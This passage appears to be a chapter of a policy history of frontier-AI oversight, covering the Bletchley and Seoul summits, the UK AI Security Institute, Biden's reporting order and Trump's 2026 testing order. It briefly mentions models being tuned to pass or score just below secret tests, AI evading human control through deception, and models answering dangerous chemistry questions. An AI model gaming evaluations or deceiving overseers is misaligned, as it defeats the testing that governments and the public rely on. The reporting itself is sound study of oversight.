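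Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check any of this. Only Anthropic knew the original start date, only Anthropic decides when it is ready, and safety work is exempt from the 14-day rule. The delay was also already in the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. The post concedes that this makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. The published policy did not oblige Anthropic to wait, and neither of the two situations in the appendix clearly applied. But Anthropic did have a reason to worry about its security, because it had just told investors that it had met the threshold at which its policy recommends protection against state-backed thieves.

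## The Bletchley and Seoul summits

Outsiders could not check Anthropic's reasons for delaying its next model because the evidence was inside the company. In 2023 the British government tried to give a public body access to that kind of evidence before a model's release. It won promises of access from the leading companies, set up an institute to test their models and hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Its AI policy had barely mentioned extreme risks as late as March of that year.

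### From the white paper to the summit

The UK government published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023. It proposed that existing regulators apply a few broad principles and that a central team watch for risks none of them covered. The white paper mentioned existential risk only briefly, in a box about that team, as an example of the "high impact but low probability" dangers the team might monitor.

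Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed a programme co-run by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called the passage in the white paper encouraging and said he looked forward to advising the government. The white paper also cited a study by Jess Whittlestone, who had worked at the centre, and Jack Clark of Anthropic on why governments should monitor AI development. Outside experts therefore had some influence on the government before the prime minister took up the subject.

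In April the government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, at first largely to build up Britain's own AI capability. The same month Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warned in the Financial Times that a race to "God-like AI" could destroy humanity.

On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak surprised them by turning from AI's economic opportunities to its risks. By its account, he asked why they had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, invited them to a summit, and got each to agree to let British officials test new models before release. The center did not publish that statement until 30 May, so either Sunak knew of it early or TIME's two sources conflated separate conversations.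 The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) includes the joint statement issued after the meeting, which lists "existential threats" among the risks discussed.

In June, Sunak announced the summit and the companies' promise of access. He told a London technology conference that AI's pioneers were warning of extreme risks, and that leading on AI therefore meant leading on safety. He had taken this belief from experts, but it also served the national interest, because Britain could not match American spending on AI but could hope to become the place where governments discussed it.

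Hogarth became chairman of the taskforce that month and turned it towards safety. Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's research agency ARIA, advised the taskforce and prepared the summit as one of Sunak's two representatives.

In July the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, presented *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper that had made "frontier AI" a category for regulators, at 10 Downing Street. Sunak's special advisers on AI attended, according to a CLTR memo that Politico saw. By September the government had renamed Hogarth's group the Frontier AI Taskforce and decided that the summit would concentrate on frontier AI. The briefing may not have caused these decisions, because Sunak was also hearing directly from the companies, some of whose staff had co-written the paper. But the experts had developed the idea before the government adopted it, which suggests that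 they persuaded the government. The government did not, however, take up the paper's proposal for licences.

### The advisers and their critics

Laurie Clarke described these advisers in Politico's *How Silicon Valley Doomers Are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans* (September 2023). She argued that advisers sympathetic to effective altruism, together with Sunak's closeness to the company heads, had pushed existential risk up the agenda. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* later alleged conflicts of interest.

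| Person | Part in the British effort | Ties that the two articles raised |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chaired the taskforce, then the institute that replaced it | Had invested in Anthropic and other AI companies |
| Matt Clifford | Prepared the summit; vice-chaired the taskforce's advisory board | Co-founded Entrepreneur First, in which Hassabis had invested |
| Yoshua Bengio | Advised the taskforce; later led the scientific report that the summit commissioned | Google had given his Montreal institute $10 million since 2016 |
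| Paul Christiano | Joined the taskforce; his research centre was one of its partners | Had worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy |
| David Krueger | Researcher on the taskforce | Had a $1 million Open Philanthropy grant |
| Jess Whittlestone | Was arranging to spend a day a week in the science department before the summit | Headed AI policy at CLTR, whose main funder the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had set up |

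Politico also found that donors linked to effective altruism had funded three of the taskforce's four new partner organisations. In June, Clifford had told a conference of effective altruists that people who cared about AI safety should join the government or go there on secondment. Luke Kemp, a researcher at CSER, objected to such placements, arguing that people with deep connections to a body could not be trusted to regulate it objectively. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute thought that a focus on future models gave the large companies a reason to take part, because they were building those models.

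The government denied that effective altruism had shaped its policy and said Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said many of its grantees supported strong regulation against the industry's wishes. Whittlestone shared the worry about corporate dominance and said she had been pressing for more independent experts at the summit. The taskforce said its appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but the department did not answer when Byline Times asked what that meant in practice.

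Google's money is poor evidence that Bengio served Google, because he had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, which would have delayed Google's work. Hogarth's investments are more serious, because his taskforce was to test the products of a company he had backed. Neither article identifies a decision that an adviser skewed to favor a company or funder.

Haydn Belfield, a CSER researcher who calls himself an effective altruist, offered Politico a different explanation. Think tanks like his had petitioned the government about extreme risks for years, and he doubted that they had got any better at it. "I just think the world's gotten worse," he said. His explanation fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window, but critics could still reply that the network's money determined which proposal was ready when the window opened.

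### What the summits asked for

About 150 representatives met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked in the Second World War. South Korea and Britain held a second, mostly virtual, summit in May 2024. Their main agreements were these:

| Agreement | Who agreed | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries, including China, and the European Union; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Identify the risks of frontier AI together, develop national policies to match, support shared research and meet again |
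| Statement on safety testing, 2 November 2023 | Ten countries, the European Union and the leading Western AI companies | Collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after release |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 | 16 companies | Publish a safety framework by the next summit, with thresholds for intolerable risk and a plan for models that reach them |

### Bargaining at Bletchley

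China's presence was the most contentious part of the guest list. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, had urged him to withdraw the invitation. In a compromise, China joined the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which gave a shared description of the danger. It is not listed as a participant in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which set out a practical arrangement for dealing with that danger and covered national security and the exchange of test results.

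To get 28 countries to agree, the drafters included something for most of them. The Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentions problems of control. It also covers bias, privacy, disinformation and help for developing countries. Governments agreed to cooperate "as appropriate" and to consider the merits of a "pro-innovation" approach, and they acknowledged that their approaches might differ. Their only promise that an outsider could easily check was to meet again in 2024.

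The final text doesn't show who asked for each qualification, but it is weaker than some participants wanted. The chair's summary, published by the UK government (2023), records that participants raised more ambitious policies but deferred them to the Korean and French summits. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor rated the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it did not mention an AI takeover.

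The United States supported the summit but kept its distance from British leadership. President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit opened, and Vice President Harris gave a separate speech on AI in London. Britain presented its new AI Safety Institute as a "global hub" for testing. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo welcomed the British institute as a partner for the one her government was setting up.

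Other governments were cautious too. Germany was "interestedly taking notice" of the institute. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said voluntary commitments would mean little without more accountability.

Descriptions of the testing agreement varied in strength. In the chair's summary, countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of new models before release. In the statement they endorsed, they "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and governments recognised a growing role in "seeing that" external evaluations happened. A company could read the statement as letting it choose its own outside tester. Ministers told the UK Parliament that companies had committed to work with the institute on testing before release, which was closer to the summary than to the statement.

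Civil society had little part in these negotiations. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was one of three civil society representatives present, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). She praised the testing commitments but warned that governments risked further entrenching the dominance of a few private companies.

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments were much more specific, largely because the drafters could borrow from existing texts. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the list of good practices that the companies affirmed. The list covers the same eight subjects as the 2023 White House pledges, in the same order. Under the new part, every signatory had to produce a company safety framework. This idea had moved from ARC Evals, a small research team, to an international agreement in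 about a year.

Each company committed to assess the risks of its frontier models and set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable. It also committed to explain how it would keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Two other provisions weaken this apparently firm promise to pause. Companies set their own thresholds, with advice from governments only "as appropriate". The signatories also stated that their approaches to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one on not developing or deploying a model, "may evolve in the future", provided they explained the changes publicly.

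In February 2026, Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its pause promise, so it can reasonably argue that it followed the second provision, the Seoul procedure for changing course. A critic could answer that the provision lets a company change its approach to a commitment but not abandon it. The text doesn't settle this, and nobody has the job of interpreting it.

At Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union also set a goal of developing shared thresholds for severe risks before the French summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. China did not join them, although the Chinese company Zhipu had signed the company commitments the day before. The French summit ended without any shared thresholds, so each company kept choosing its own.

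### Who met the February 2025 deadline

The companies had until the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 to publish their frameworks. In March 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, including those of Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the first 16 signatories. Ten of the 16 had therefore published a framework by then, or nine if xAI's draft is excluded.

| Position at the Paris summit | First 16 signatories |
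|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published one after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Published a draft | xAI |
| Not on METR's list | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Five of the six companies in the second group published in February itself, as did xAI, though xAI took about six months to produce the final version it had promised within three. The deadline seems to have prompted companies to act that might otherwise have done nothing. This is the clearest evidence in favour of the summits, because the White House pledges had no deadline and produced nothing comparable.

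The commitments apply only to frontier models, which some of the missing companies could say they did not have, but the promise to publish a framework made no exception for such companies. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in 2026. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added further signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, while a third of the original signatories had yet to deliver.

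### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that a company broke the Seoul commitments concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published a short account of its safety testing about three weeks later, followed by a fuller report. That August, 60 British legislators from several parties signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by Britain's institute.

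The legislators had a good case based on the purpose of the commitments, but a weaker one based on the wording. People need safety information most when a model is new, and a report that arrives weeks later cannot influence the decision to release it. However, the Seoul companies promised "public transparency" about how they carried out the commitments, and an explanation of how governments and other outsiders were involved, without promising either by the day of release. Google's reply also left open whether the institute had tested the model before its public release. The commitments contained no procedure for resolving such a complaint, and the letter led to no penalty.

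### Access before release

Officials and companies had negotiated the promise of "early or priority access" before working out what it meant, and it had caused trouble from the start. TIME reports that the government first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused, because giving their most valuable property to one government would invite the same request from others. Officials then realised they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface, dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

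That raised another problem. If testers used the companies' own computers, employees could watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. The two sides settled on an exchange:

- The companies would not log the institute's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves.
- The testers would not type classified information into the models.

The second condition forced the institute to test for dangerous knowledge indirectly. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, explained that a tester can ask for help with an experiment on a harmless virus instead of a deadly one. If the model gives detailed help, it could give the same help with the deadly virus.

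Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not yet allowed it. When asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the department replied that the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

The record then improved. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* counted more than 30 models in 2026. It also reported that the institute had found over a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, the institute was the only body outside the United States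 able to judge the model's safety, and it published an evaluation within a week. The article's author holds a Google Public Policy Fellowship and writes warmly about the institute throughout, but these claims describe specific events.

The GPT-5 account, if it is right, partly answers TIME's concern that the institute had not shown whether its tests made models safer. The institute still often keeps its results private, so outsiders can't tell how often companies act on its findings. It also can't certify a model as safe. Irving says the science isn't strong enough to rule out every risk, and that some of the necessary experiments can only happen inside the companies. The institute has no power to delay a release, and it depends for access on the goodwill of the companies it examines. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME.

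Most leading developers therefore keep to the arrangement most of the time, and it has survived several expensive product launches. But it has lasted partly because the government dropped the demands the companies disliked most.

### The institute after Sunak

The institute has outlasted the governments of both Sunak, who lost the general election of July 2024, and his successor, Keir Starmer. Both Labour governments since then have added to its funds. Mint's *AI oversight* reported in September 2026 that the institute had received £240 million in 2025 and spent about £66 million a year, while its American counterpart had $10 million. The following month the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute employed over a hundred technical experts.

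The UK's AI Safety Institute survived, but its aims changed. In 2023 ministers told Parliament that it would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, argues that Britain was falling in line with the Trump administration. She points out that the institute's public materials now refer to "societal resilience" instead of "societal impacts" and no longer mention unequal outcomes.

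Work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control had been central to the institute from the beginning, and it continued. In October 2026 the government was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and the institute was evaluating the newest models. Rachovitsa's claim that the institute now studies only security risks therefore goes too far, if it means risks from outside attackers. Research on bias and discrimination, which the critics of 2023 had wanted more of, suffered most.

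Unlike the Seoul commitments, the institute has staff who would resist closure, a budget that ministers can announce, and expertise that a new government can use for its own purposes. Companies also benefit from the institute, because it finds flaws in their models but cannot punish them. No minister loses anything if a signatory ignores the Seoul commitments. Their text is still on the government's website, but companies have rewritten the frameworks it called for.

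### Paris and New Delhi

The summits' names roughly reflect their changing aims. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

The Seoul companies were due to report at the Paris summit, but France devoted much more of the meeting to investment, jobs and access to AI. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Rachovitsa treats the British refusal as part of a turn away from safety. The British government said it refused because the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. That explanation is at least consistent with Bletchley's priorities, although it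 was also convenient for Britain to side with the United States.

In New Delhi, companies made new voluntary commitments to share data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These commitments are useful, but they are more about spreading AI's benefits than preventing catastrophe, and they did not renew the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model.

One product of Bletchley that has kept its original purpose is a report on the science of AI risk, which the countries there asked Bengio to lead. A hundred experts worked on the 2025 edition, with an advisory panel from 30 countries that included the United States and China. Governments could keep supporting the report while disagreeing about policy, because it did not commit them to anything.

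Britain now hopes to revive the diplomacy through the G20 group of large economies. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, has promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to develop a "new global code" (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

### The bill that never came

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In its first legislative programme, that July, the Labour government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026) reports that neither the draft bill expected by the end of 2024 nor the consultation expected in late 2025 appeared. The legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill.

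A law could have required companies to give the institute access and information, so that it didn't need to stay on good terms with them. TIME suggested that ministers hesitated because the companies can expand or withdraw an industry that the government is counting on for growth, and because Britain has little jurisdiction over most of them.

Pressure to legislate grew after the break-ins of summer 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, but without government support it had little chance of becoming law. Narayan told a party conference audience that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese asked John Buyers, a technology lawyer, about this claim, and Buyers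 said that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners, but the law does not forbid it to train. Even if copyright law did ban training in Britain, the ban would not affect models built in California and used in Britain.

Narayan had said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", but by 12 October he had promised to legislate "wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Days later the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the addition as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain will have a legal power to demand some of the access that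 Sunak obtained by asking.

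## Presidential orders on frontier AI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, giving the US government a legal power to demand information from AI developers. The order made part of that summer's White House pledges mandatory. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and sixteen months later his staff were negotiating a voluntary substitute.

### The duty to report

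Under the pledges, each company decided what to tell the government. The order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to start requiring reports within 90 days. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers four subjects:

- **Training:** any training run under way or planned, and how the company protects it from attack
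- **Weights:** who owns and holds a model's weights, and how they secure them
- **Tests:** the results of red-teaming, including tests for help with biological weapons, for finding and exploiting software flaws, and for self-replication
- **Computing clusters:** the location and total power of any very large cluster

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they learned mainly from biological sequences. It also applied to computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the main threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. The government would therefore learn about a data centre that could train such a model even if nobody had yet used it to do so.

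The order drew its legal force from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents emergency control over domestic industry. Trump and Biden had both used the law during the Covid-19 pandemic. Fortune (2023) reported that the government could sue companies that did not comply, but OpenAI welcomed the order.

The companies had little reason to resist the reporting requirement. Until the government's standards agency, NIST, issued guidance on red-teaming, they had to report only the tests they had chosen to run. The reporting section gave officials no power to delay a release, even if the results were alarming. The reports went to the government, not the public, so whether the companies complied is unknown. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting regular and permanent, but it had not adopted the rule when Biden left office.

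### Who wrote the order

Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had put Bruce Reed in charge of AI strategy. In the spring of 2023, according to Politico's profile *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, Reed wondered whether the public was worried enough and invited in Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two colleagues. According to TheBlaze's summary of an NBC News report, Biden also asked Barack Obama to consult with the White House team, and Obama gave Zients, Reed and the national security adviser his views on the order.

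Biden took a close personal interest. His Cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings. Fortune (2023) reports that his final review of the text was planned for 30 minutes and lasted 70.

The best-documented outside contribution came from RAND, whose scientist Jeff Alstott had circulated a plan for licensing AI that April. Politico reported in December 2023 that a senior RAND information scientist and his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked mainly on section 4, which contains the reporting duty. A RAND spokesman described the contribution more modestly as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes RAND's general defence that it exists to research important topics and share the results.

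Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The match is striking, but Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing. RAND may already have been sending drafts to the White House by then, so the testimony could have described what officials had agreed to do.

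Even so, few other provisions in these commitments can be traced so clearly to wording that experts wrote first. The July white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* is another likely source for the text, since it had already included two of the three examples of a dangerous capability, helping non-experts make weapons and evading human control through deception. This is good evidence that experts persuaded the White House. But the White House adopted the reporting of tests, which the leading companies had already promised to run, rather than the licensing that both Alstott's plan and the white paper had proposed.

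Funding from Open Philanthropy complicates RAND's role in the order. After its first grant, in April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million for Matheny to spend as he chose. He divided it among a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a fund for policy research. He allocated none of it to work on the order, so the gift does not show that Open Philanthropy shaped the order.

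### What opponents objected to

Cruz complained that the order would let officials control speech by labelling opinions they disliked as harms, and that it allowed them to monitor every company even considering an AI model. He also thought it protected established developers, to which RAND had ties, since Matheny sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The complaint about speech was exaggerated but had some basis in the text. The tests named in section 4 concerned weapons, hacking and self-replication, but the order's definition of red-teaming included looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". NIST was to write the guidance on what companies tested, and a future NIST could have stretched that guidance to cover speech. The second complaint does not account for the threshold, which excluded nearly every developer. The threshold also weakens the third, because a start-up had nothing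 to report until it could afford one of the largest training runs in the world. Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, though its main donor owned part of one.

Another criticism concerned the government's own use of AI. The Federalist (2024) quoted Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, who feared that the order's safety rules ignored agencies' budgets and would stop them from adopting useful tools. Someone could hold this practical objection and still fully support the reporting duty.

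A RAND paper of April 2024, quoted in Cruz's letter, identified the order's biggest weakness, which was that it "could be overturned by a new president". The paper advised Congress to consider something more permanent, but Congress did not act.

### What went and what stayed

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, counted more than 100 requirements for federal agencies in Biden's order. They did not all have the same fate:

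| Part of Biden's policy | After 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Duty to report training runs, test results and clusters | Ended |
| Proposed regulation on reporting | Never adopted |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Two new memoranda aimed at faster use and purchasing |
| US AI Safety Institute | Continued, under two later names |
| The institute's 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Continued; renegotiated by May 2026 |

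The institute had never depended on the Defense Production Act. It was part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency, and companies gave it their models by agreement. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a retreat from regulation. Its main work, testing models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

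That work expanded on 5 May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to testing before release. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* explains that developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Experts from other agencies can take part. Biden's order had given the government only the companies' own test results, so on this point the voluntary arrangement that outlasted his presidency was more demanding than his mandate.

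The centre itself has fared less well. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to become its director, but lost the job after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within months. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, which Congress had begun asking about in August.

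The centre had also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October the administration planned to send three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some observers told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more attention and money. Others feared that political staff would soften its findings to suit the industry. Outsiders would struggle to notice such changes because the centre was not publishing reports.

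Some work still reaches the public through partners. In October, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, released 600 chemistry questions under a partnership with the centre announced in February 2025. The questions have both innocent and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered them even after recognising that the request might be dangerous.

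### The cancelled signing

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, brought federal oversight back onto the agenda. Within weeks, the administration was close to adopting many of the policies it had rejected, according to Goldman (2026) in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*.

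The proposal became weaker at almost every stage:

| Version | Access for the government | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Early draft, spring 2026 | Review before release | Yes |
| Draft for signing on 21 May | Up to 90 days | No |
| Technology companies' request | 14 days | No |
| Order signed on 2 June | Up to 30 days | No |

In early May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that new models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to the advocacy group Encode. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded that the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers. Officials then spent weeks on the wording. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead role in testing, while the intelligence agencies wanted that role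 for themselves.

Anthropic and OpenAI indicated support for the voluntary draft. More than 60 of Trump's political allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, wanted him to go further and require powerful models to pass a government test. In a poll released by the Future of Life Institute, 79% of Republican voters favoured testing before release. The institute campaigns for such rules, which is a reason for some caution about its figure, but Kahn notes that other polls also found most Republicans fearful about AI.

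David Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March but still attended briefings on the order, where he reportedly said he would not oppose it. He changed his mind the night before the planned signing. On the morning of 21 May he phoned Trump, surprising White House staff. He argued that voluntary review would in practice work like a licence and slow releases, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Trump called off the ceremony while some invited executives were on their way to Washington. He told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

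Accounts conflict over who else intervened. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had joined Sacks in persuading the White House against signing, helped by sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. The Washington Post also reported last-minute calls from all three. *Who killed Trump's AI order* (Pigman, 2026) recounts that Musk and Meta denied this. Musk wrote that he still did not know what the order contained and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said that Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump only afterwards.

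Sacks's call is well established, since several news organisations reported it and it fits his public arguments. The allegations against the other two come from anonymous sources. Musk's denial is broader than Meta's, because if he had not seen the order, he could hardly have lobbied against its details. Meta's statement concerns only the timing of a conversation with the president and does not address what its staff may have said to other officials.

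### What the bargaining changed

Trump discussed the order with Sacks and White House staff on 1 June and signed a new version privately the next day. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with shortening the review and keeping it voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had also pushed for a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a government licence.

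But most of this was in the version Trump had refused to sign. Tech Policy Press compared the texts and found that the May draft was already voluntary and ruled out licensing. If Sacks won those points, he did so before 21 May. The cancellation itself led to a cut of 60 days and some smaller edits. One edit formally included the Secretary of Commerce among the officials consulted. This was less than the department had wanted, since the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered.

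Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who works at the lobbying firm BGR, thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger dispute. In the firm's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he called the signed order practically the same document as before the delay. That seems right about the text. What Sacks feared most could also still happen, because the clause against licensing limits only how officials may read this order. It can't stop a later president from signing a different order or Congress from passing a law.

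Hardly anyone in this episode disputed that the danger was real. Even Sacks accepted that the concerns about Mythos were legitimate. The demonstration had convinced the participants, who then bargained over the number of days, the agencies involved and the word "voluntary".

### The June order in use

Order 14409, as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints it, gave agencies 60 days to set up a review in three steps:

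1. The NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare.

The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, who may have the model for some time before the public does. The order does not specify what happens if the reviewers find something dangerous. It is also narrower than Biden's, which covered biological weapons and loss of control as well as hacking. Other sections deal with the government's own cyber defences and set up a clearinghouse for companies and agencies to coordinate repairs to software flaws.

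Anthropic called the order an important step. OpenAI said much the same, but published a paper that day asking for compulsory testing by CAISI, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI's motives may be mixed, since compulsory testing would suit rich companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Critics quoted in Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) called the order performative. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Register he worried that an administration could use the third step against companies it was quarrelling with.

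The administration soon applied pressure without the order. Later in June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing its two most powerful models with foreign nationals, because it feared users could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic temporarily disabled access to both models and made changes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were annoyed by the inconsistent treatment and hoped the new framework would settle the rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* called these case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy".

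The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not reveal its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* reports, citing Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. But the companies had not seen the details of the final version on the day officials were due to brief them, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

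Keeping the hacking tests secret is reasonable, because a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. Hiding the procedure is harder to justify, because a company outside the first briefings would need to read it before deciding whether to take part. Hiding the procedure also makes it impossible to assess the framework's use. Companies give models to the government, but they were already doing so under their agreements with CAISI before Trump signed anything, and Semafor's sources expected the framework to mirror those reviews. It is not publicly known whether any company has gone through the 30-day process.

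The framework may also have affected Britain's access to new models. The Washington Times (2026) reported that, during the negotiations, companies feared a long American review could keep them from sharing models with allied governments for testing. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that Britain's institute would not get the two companies' latest models. The institute had regained access by mid-October, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190*, but it is unclear whether the American review caused the interruption.

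### What outlasts a president

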